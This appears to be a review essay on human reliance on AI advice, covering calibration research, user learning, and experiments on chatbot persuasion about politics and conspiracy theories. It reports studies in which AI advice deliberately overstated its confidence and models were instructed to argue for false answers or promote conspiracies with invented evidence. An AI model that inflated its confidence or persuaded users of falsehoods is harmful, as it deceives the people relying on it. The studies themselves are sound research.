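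Three groups of about 100 people each saw the same AI figures but different samples of cards. The researchers skewed one group's sample to pull people's own estimates towards the AI's figure, and this produced the worst alignment. They skewed the second group's sample the other way and didn't skew the third's.

The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the colour that was more common in the pile. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Yet the AI in the worst-aligned group had the lowest calibration error of the three in practice, by the usual measure (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090).

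It isn't clear that the theorem explains why people did better. The best score a rule-following player could achieve was almost the same in all three groups, so the theoretical limit can't explain a gap of 15 points. A simpler explanation is that people whose cards pulled them towards the AI's figure disagreed with it less often, and so had fewer chances to learn that their first guess was wrong.

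A fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's figures using data from 302 other players. This is the only comparison that changed the AI and left the user's information alone, as a developer would have to. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved slightly, by about two percentage points, and the evidence of improvement was strong only for rounds in which the first guess was already right.

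Alignment might matter more for how quickly people learn to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares learning with and without it. Without alignment, a user must learn the right decision for every combination of her confidence and the model's, which means 400 combinations if she has four levels of confidence and the model can give 100 different percentages. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, and decide "yes" when the model's confidence is above the relevant one.

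The paper measures the cost of learning by regret, the total value lost over *T* decisions compared with always deciding optimally. For any learner, there are situations where regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H|·|B|·*T*), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels that the user and the model have. Under perfect alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(|H|·*T* log *T*), which doesn't depend on the number of levels the model uses. This result assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. The paper tested the algorithm only on data from two earlier experiments, so it doesn't show that people learn faster.

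### Advice that overstates its confidence

If users don't respond to confidence figures as they should, a developer could distort the figures to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, naming cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing whether someone had a high income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and more accurate than most individuals.

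In a first round of data collection, people moved their marker only about half the time. On paintings, they were right 63.7% of the time before the advice and 75.5% after it, but they would have been right about 90% of the time if they had always copied the advice.

The researchers trained a small neural network on this data to predict how people respond to advice. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence figures that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. The distortion never changed which answer the advice favoured. It raised the confidence figures throughout, giving even the most doubtful advice a substantial minimum.

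New participants saw either the original figures or the inflated ones. Among Americans, the inflated figures improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only the painting and city tasks, those who saw the inflated figures were 5.2 points more accurate (8.5 on paintings and 1.7 on cities). The advice was most accurate on those two tasks, so the British gain is probably larger than the average gain across all four.

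Overstatement can help when users give a model's advice too little weight. Suppose the model is 80% sure, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the user gives its log-odds half the weight they deserve. She will treat the advice as odds of 2 to 1. If the model states 94%, or about 16 to 1, she will treat it as 4 to 1, which is correct. Kong and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers gave chat models about a quarter of the proper weight, so the model would have to state 99.6% for them to treat its advice as 4 to 1.

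Giving the AI's advice more influence helps only if the advice is usually right when it disagrees with the person. If people and the AI made their errors independently, the AI would be right in about 84% of disagreements on paintings, so most of the extra switches to its answer would be improvements. On sarcasm, where people were right 72.7% of the time and the AI 78.1%, the AI would be right in only 57% of disagreements, and many of the extra switches to right answers would be offset by switches to wrong ones. Consistent with this, the gains in the experiment were larger on the tasks with more accurate advice.

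The obvious drawback is dishonesty. A model that is right 80% of the time but reports 94% confidence misstates its own accuracy, and it would lose points on any benchmark that scored its calibration. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

The benefit may not last, either. Participants never found out which answers were right, so they could not notice the inflation. A user who learned that "94%" meant 80% would discount it, and the developer would have to inflate the figures further to get the same effect. Inflation keeps the figures in the same order, so an experienced user could in principle translate them back, but it also raises the minimum, which narrows the range and makes doubtful answers harder to recognise. Users also differ in how much weight they give advice, so inflation that corrects someone who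 underweights it will mislead someone who already takes it at face value.

A later experiment found that people improved less with an overconfident AI than with a calibrated one. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify American cities in photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points from their first answer to their final one with the calibrated AI, compared with 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident AI.

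The two results are compatible. Unaided people got 65.1% of these photographs right, only about five points below the AI, so they had little to gain from trusting it more. In the earlier experiment, the AI was up to 26 points better than unaided people. Li and colleagues' experiment also used a weak definition of "calibrated", which required only that average confidence match average accuracy. Model A would meet that standard.

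Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers told people in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not detectably more than without the warning. Learning that the AI's confidence was inflated had apparently made them doubt its answers, which were as accurate as before.

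### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

A more honest way to take readers into account is to train the model on what they conclude from its text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by the forecasts readers make. A user reads a paragraph she requested on some topic, and later uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for her if her forecasts are calibrated, so that answers she puts at 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. The definition applies to a paragraph with many claims and any mixture of words and numbers, and the same model can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

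They applied it to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two training stages, using trivia questions that another model had turned into requests such as "Write a paragraph about...".

The first stage taught the model to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, the untrained model wrote eight paragraphs. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged them into one and added confidence statements based on how often each claim had appeared. If nearly all the paragraphs named the same band, for example, Claude 2 might state 90% confidence in that band. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to produce such summaries directly.

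The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce text that earns a higher reward. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to the trivia question, and the reward was

reward = log(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the evidence makes one 60% likely. A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% confident in that answer earns −0.67 on average, while one that leaves her 95% confident earns −1.23. The rule also rewards discrimination. If readers adopted the confidence of the two models at the start of this section, and each question had two possible answers, Model B would earn −0.35 on average and Model A −0.50.

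Asking Claude for a forecast at every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability. One term in the reward kept the probabilities adding up to one. Another kept the model close to its first-stage behaviour, which limited how far it could exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

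For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 2 7B with a reward for factual correctness alone, as a developer might to raise a benchmark score. Human readers then judged paragraphs from all three versions on about 1,000 trivia questions.

| | Trained for factuality | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Accuracy, human readers | 59.6% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
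| Calibration error, simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Accuracy, simulated reader | 63.3% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| Correlation between human and simulated confidence | 0.993 | 0.618 | 0.626 |

Readers of the fully trained model made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of the factuality-trained one, with no loss of accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The factuality-trained model expressed almost no doubt, so readers put its answers at close to 100%, and its calibration error is just the share of questions it got wrong, 40.4%. A model that added "I'm 60% sure" to every paragraph would have had an error near zero. Band and colleagues knew this and checked that their model's confidence varied widely and matched its accuracy across the range, so it behaved more like Model B than Model A.

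The simulated reader matched people well on average but less well on individual paragraphs. For the fully trained model, its confidence correlated with human readers' confidence at 0.626, compared with 0.886 between two people reading the same paragraph. It also agreed less with people about whether the paragraph's leading answer was right than two people did with each other (0.739 versus 0.850, corrected for chance).

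Even these figures may be too high for ordinary readers. The researchers chose 15 annotators from 117 candidates by testing them on unambiguous examples, then removed five whose agreement with Claude later fell sharply. Most of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation.

The human test also measured something narrower than belief. Annotators could see the correct answer, and they were told to read the paragraph literally and ignore anything they already knew. They reported what probability the paragraph supported for its leading answer and whether that answer was right. The results show that people can decode the model's confidence, but not what readers would believe after weighing it against their own knowledge, which is where the card players and the users in the theorem have difficulty.

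Calibration was weaker on questions unlike those in training. The simulated reader's calibration error rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones. Better calibration also does not make up for a large gap in knowledge. When given ordinary GPT-4 paragraphs, the simulated reader answered 78% of a sample of the trivia questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.220. Someone with no knowledge of the subject would answer more questions correctly with GPT-4 than with the model trained for calibration, but would be overconfident.

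A successor, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), revises replies after a model has written them, so it doesn't require retraining. Different readers take the same wording to mean different probabilities, so the system represents a reply's confidence as a spread of values instead of a single number. It estimates this spread, shifts its average to match how often such replies are right, and looks up hedging expressions that convey roughly the corrected spread. A language model then rewrites the reply using those expressions.

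Across five models and three sets of questions, the reported improvements reach 58% in calibration and 66% on a measure that penalises a reply most heavily when it is wrong and readers agree that it sounds confident. These are model-side scores because language models stand in for the readers and rate how confident each reply sounds. That is weaker evidence than the annotators' judgements in the 2024 study, especially as this method relies on verbal hedges, which people interpret less consistently than percentages.

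The correction also changes only the level of confidence. Its formula shifts the averages but normally keeps them in the same order, so it can turn an overconfident model that discriminates well into something like Model B. If a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the correction would produce Model A.

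## How users learn, or fail to learn, when to rely on a model

A confidence figure or a hedge helps users only if they know how much to trust it. To learn this, they have to check some of the model's answers against the truth and remember the results.

If a user checks fifty of a model's answers and finds six wrong, the model's true error rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 24% (a 95% interval). Learning where the model fails takes longer, because she needs to see several errors of the same kind. Just to see five errors of any kind, she must check about 21 answers if the model is wrong 24% of the time, 42 if it is wrong 12% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 1% of the time. If she checks only one answer in ten, she must ask the 1% model about 5,000 questions to see five errors. As models improve, their users have fewer chances to learn about the errors that remain.

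One respondent to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." A benchmark score gives that frequency only for the benchmark's own questions.

### Rare errors and the time spent checking

Users can become less accurate with a better model if they stop checking, as in the earlier example. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that even a user who checks exactly as much as she should may not become more accurate when the model improves.

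Suppose a share *w* of a model's drafts contain an error. The user checks each draft for *V* minutes, and an error takes *m* minutes to find on average, so the chance of missing it is exp(−*V*/*m*). A missed error costs *D* minutes more than a caught one. Leaving out the cost of repairs, which she cannot avoid, each draft costs her on average

*V* + *w*·*D*·exp(−*V*/*m*) minutes

This is lowest when *w*·exp(−*V*/*m*) = *m*/*D*. The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error, and the right side doesn't depend on how good the model is. In Lijo's example, *m* is 5 minutes and *D* is 590, so 0.85% of drafts go out wrong. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the user cuts her checking from 12.3 minutes to 8.9, and 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. Her *r*, the chance of ending up right when the model is wrong, falls from about 0.92 to 0.83, which exactly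 cancels the model's gain and makes pass-through zero.

If the model's error rate is below 0.85%, checking its drafts isn't worthwhile and the user should stop. Once she stops, her accuracy rises with the model's. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, she would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumed chance of missing an error and on the user knowing the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and she believes it is 1%, she checks for less than a minute and lets through 8.5% of drafts with errors. Lijo tested this mistake on AI reviewers checking figures in short business briefs. When a reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test included no people, but *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*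 (2026) cites well-documented findings that people monitoring for a signal get worse at detecting it as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

### Learning from a record of right and wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn from talking with an assistant how reliable it is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They got about half right.

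Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

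The table shows the share who switched in the fifth conversation, according to the assistant's record in the first four.

| | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
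| Experiment 3, one-line hint | yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Experiment 3, one-line hint | no | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| Experiment 4, AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they followed an assistant with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 provides the strongest evidence that feedback caused the difference, because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not.

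In Experiment 3, however, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The 67% is the share of people it talked out of something they knew, so it doesn't measure good judgement. Without feedback, the figure was 38%, and with about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Feedback correctly taught people that the assistant was reliable, but this made them more vulnerable to its one error.

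People without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they trusted the assistant no less in the fifth conversation, even after resisting several wrong answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Earlier experiments found that people could judge human advisers without feedback, but those advisers often gave numerical estimates, and a wildly wrong date is easier to recognise than a fluent argument for the wrong one of two options.

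### Confidence, truth and human advisers

How sure people were at the start greatly affected whether they adopted the assistant's answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, average confidence on the fifth question was low, at 21% to 23%. Even after seeing the assistant proved wrong four times in a row, 61% adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

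The advantage of arguing for the truth also depended on how confident people were at the start. The researchers pooled conversations in which the assistant's record could not have influenced the result. They estimate that the assistant was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth if people started out 50% confident. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. Only 21% of participants' initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Since people tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, a false answer will often persuade them about as well as a true one.

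In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded people 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time, but a human adviser's record made little difference. The human advisers were not experts, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor or an experienced colleague. They often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the AI.

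In their first conversation with the AI, 83% of people adopted its answer when it disagreed with them. After four correct answers, 90% did, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they see errors.

Participants earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The assistant was also trying to persuade people of false answers, and deliberate persuasion may be harder to resist than an unintentional error.

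### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who isn't sure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. All were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some had access to answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong.

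In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know". The AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4, while participants in the other studies had to ask for it.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
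| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payments, people with the AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it (9.2% versus 27.5%, averaged over Studies 2 to 4). They did so despite answering more questions, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct ones.

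Study 2 also measured confidence. Without payments, people who didn't have the AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so they were almost perfectly calibrated on average. With the AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. With payments, confidence was 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it.

Payments made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and overrode it more. But using it still lost them money. Based on the Study 3 figures, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without the AI.

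The advice was usually wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had no way of knowing the advice was unreliable. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and most of them had probably found chatbots right more often than not on other subjects. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so it is reasonable to adopt an answer from a source that is usually right. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same drop in "I don't know" responses would mostly be an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these responses fall as much when the AI is usually right.

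The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers more than refusals gives developers a reason to make models decline such questions. If a model said it didn't know the colour of the uniform, its users might go back to admitting that they didn't know either, but the experiments didn't include a model that declined.

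### The same users with right and wrong answers

In the first experiment of *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people worked on seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and about two thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave randomized whether it gave the right answer or the tempting one on each puzzle. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

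People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right (*c*) and 31.5% when it was wrong (*r*), so pass-through is about 0.40. If *c* and *r* stayed the same, access would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 36% of the time, and people with access to an AI that was right 90% of the time would solve 67% of the puzzles.

Access to AI raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence didn't fall detectably in those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 people in a third experiment could earn a 20-cent bonus and saw immediately whether each answer was right. Shaw and Nave report that uncritical acceptance of the AI's answers persisted despite the bonus and feedback.

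*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people were poor at telling a model's right suggestions from its wrong ones. On questions where the model had low confidence, they adopted 77.0% of its right suggestions and 61.0% of its wrong ones.

### How fast beliefs about a model change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar checking, 60% for travel planning and 90% for the picture questions. In each round people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

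People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user believes a model is right 75% of the time and gives that belief the weight of 20 observed answers. A new version then gets 18 of the next 20 right. Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to (15 + 18)/40 = 82.5%, but if she revised it only half as far, it would rise to about 79%.

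Users lose less by being slow to notice an improvement than by trusting a model too much. In Lijo's example, where the true error rate is 10%, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per draft, counting the damage from missed errors, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, since the tasks were unrelated and a rational user should start afresh. That is right for this experiment, where the researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. With a real model, some carry-over seems sensible, because a system that does well at one task is presumably more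 likely to do well at others. But carry-over can mislead users when a model improves unevenly. If they rate a new version 30 points more accurate on factual questions, they may start out rating it 9 to 12 points more accurate on planning, where it may be no better. Such a mistaken belief would affect reliance, because people let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing better and worse models. In it, 577 Americans each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a try would be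 worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. An accuracy gain worth 20 cents therefore raised bids by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, but that should have lowered all the bids by the same proportion.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The difference was small and not significant (23 cents versus 25).

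### Over weeks and months

Outside an experiment, users get feedback only occasionally and can forget it. Some users of AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported checking later tasks more carefully after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that after people rejected advice that contradicted something they were at least 90% sure of, their movement towards the next recommendation fell by less than one percentage point, and the evidence for even this small effect is only suggestive.

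Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individual users' habits barely changed. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 2% at most. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The logs don't record whether anyone checked or believed an answer. Still, if people rarely change even what they ask for, they may not change how they check answers unless something prompts them to.

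*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and suggests that they may have drifted towards over-relying on AI for complex technical tasks, but the evidence is largely self-reported.

No published study appears to have made a chatbot more accurate partway through use and measured the effect on its users' beliefs. In the game with the labelling assistant Marvin, the assistant did become more accurate midway, but players saw the outcome of every decision.

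### Which results apply to better models

The results from the always-wrong assistant and the film questions show how people respond to bad advice they can't recognise. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they apply only to the other 5% of questions, and only when the model answers instead of declining. They don't show how people would use such a model overall.

People's high trust from the first conversation is more relevant, and it is partly good news. If most people already adopt a model's answers, they can benefit from a better version without learning that it is better, because they will adopt its corrected answers as readily as they adopted the earlier wrong ones.

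The increase from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3 also applies to better models, because it concerns a single error after a good record. How much accuracy users lose depends on how rare such errors are. If a good record lowers *r* by 29 points and the model is wrong 5% of the time, the user loses about 1.5 points of accuracy overall. A rise of about 1.5 points in *c* would offset this loss, and people probably do accept more of a good model's right answers when they trust it more.

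This is hard to measure directly because researchers also see fewer errors as models improve. To estimate *r* to within 5 points when it is around 0.30, they need about 320 wrong answers. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that takes about 6,400 answers, or 320 people answering 20 questions each. Researchers can save money by adding errors, but participants who get feedback will then learn about a less reliable model.

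## Whether truthful models correct beliefs about politics and conspiracies

People who ask a chatbot about immigration or vaccines may already hold a view, and they will probably never see a verified answer to check the chatbot's against. The effect on their beliefs therefore depends mostly on the chatbot's answer and how they respond to it.

### Research with a chatbot or a search engine

The largest trials of ordinary political research come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people around the time of the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

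They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people in the UK. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of these issues, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine for their research, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral.

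People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less on the issues they had researched. Since their belief in the true statements rose, they had not merely become warier. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the gains from chatbots and search engines as almost exactly the same. Beliefs changed less on the issues people hadn't researched, so answering the questions twice can't explain the whole gain.

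In separate trials, the researchers gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to support either whatever the user already thought (the "sycophantic" version) or a side chosen at random (the "persuasive" version). Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned. But a response can favor one side without containing false claims, so these versions may have been about as accurate as the ordinary one.

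The trials show that people can learn from a chatbot, but not that they would learn more from a more truthful one, because the researchers didn't vary truthfulness. The three models may all have been accurate enough on these much-discussed issues that any differences between them didn't matter. The trials used 16 statements on four issues, so they could also have missed a small difference. The chatbots had no web access, which most now have, and some people in the search group may have read AI summaries at the top of their results.

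Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. But in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, an experiment on current news conducted in India and elsewhere, people who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation. GPT-4o also retrieved less relevant articles than Google News did. Recent news is harder for a model than long-running policy debates, which may explain why the two papers' results differ.

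### Models told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory

A more direct test is to change what the model says. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. They then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A typical participant sent four or five messages.

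The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

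The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false when it was told to promote the theory. A separate model with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

| | Change when told to promote | Change when told to debunk | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
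| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Jones and colleagues similarly found that arguing for the truth gives an assistant little advantage with people who start out unsure.

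However, equal changes in belief don't affect accuracy equally. About 91% of the theories were false. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, someone who starts at 55 on a false theory has a Brier score of 0.30. Debunking that lowers her rating to 43 improves the score by about 0.12, while promotion that raises it to 69 worsens the score by about 0.17.

The averages also don't show that beliefs changed differently in the two groups. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly abandon theirs.

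People didn't penalise the model for misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting version as more informative than the debunking version, and its arguments as stronger. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after promotion than after debunking.

Nearly all the theories were false, so the experiments can't show whether debunking improved people's judgement or made them more sceptical in general. In the first experiment, debunking also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. That is probably an improvement, but a test that could distinguish better judgement from general scepticism would need to include some true claims that sound like conspiracy theories.

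### What the instruction to be accurate changed

The instruction cut the effect of promotion by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations.

Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these refusals, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard version's. If it had complied every time, the average effect would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.6, and refusals account for the remaining drop to 4.6. This split is rough, because the model presumably refused most often when it had few facts to support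 the theory.

GPT-4o had the same knowledge with and without the instruction, so it would have scored about the same on a test of factual recall either way. The seven-point difference in people's beliefs came from what the model would state. The fourth experiment supports the same explanation. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. People believed the theory less after talking with GPT-5.2, even when the researchers had told the model to promote it.

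Truthfulness benchmarks usually test whether a model gives the right answer. To predict results like these, they would also have to measure what the model does when an operator (the company or person who sets up the chatbot) tells it to mislead. Most users will never talk with a chatbot that has such instructions, so the experiments show how a dishonest operator could affect beliefs rather than how chatbots usually affect them.

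### Corrections and mock posts

Everyone in the promotion groups then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o reviewed the earlier conversation with them and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

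The correction removed the harm, but the people who received it still ended up believing the theory more than people who had only a debunking conversation, whose belief fell by about 12 to 13 points. The correction was also unusually favourable because it came immediately, addressed each false claim, and began with an admission that the earlier conversation had probably been misleading. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out.

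In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share each one. After conversations that debunked the theory, the share who would probably post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After conversations that promoted the theory, the share who would probably post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly more than chance. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

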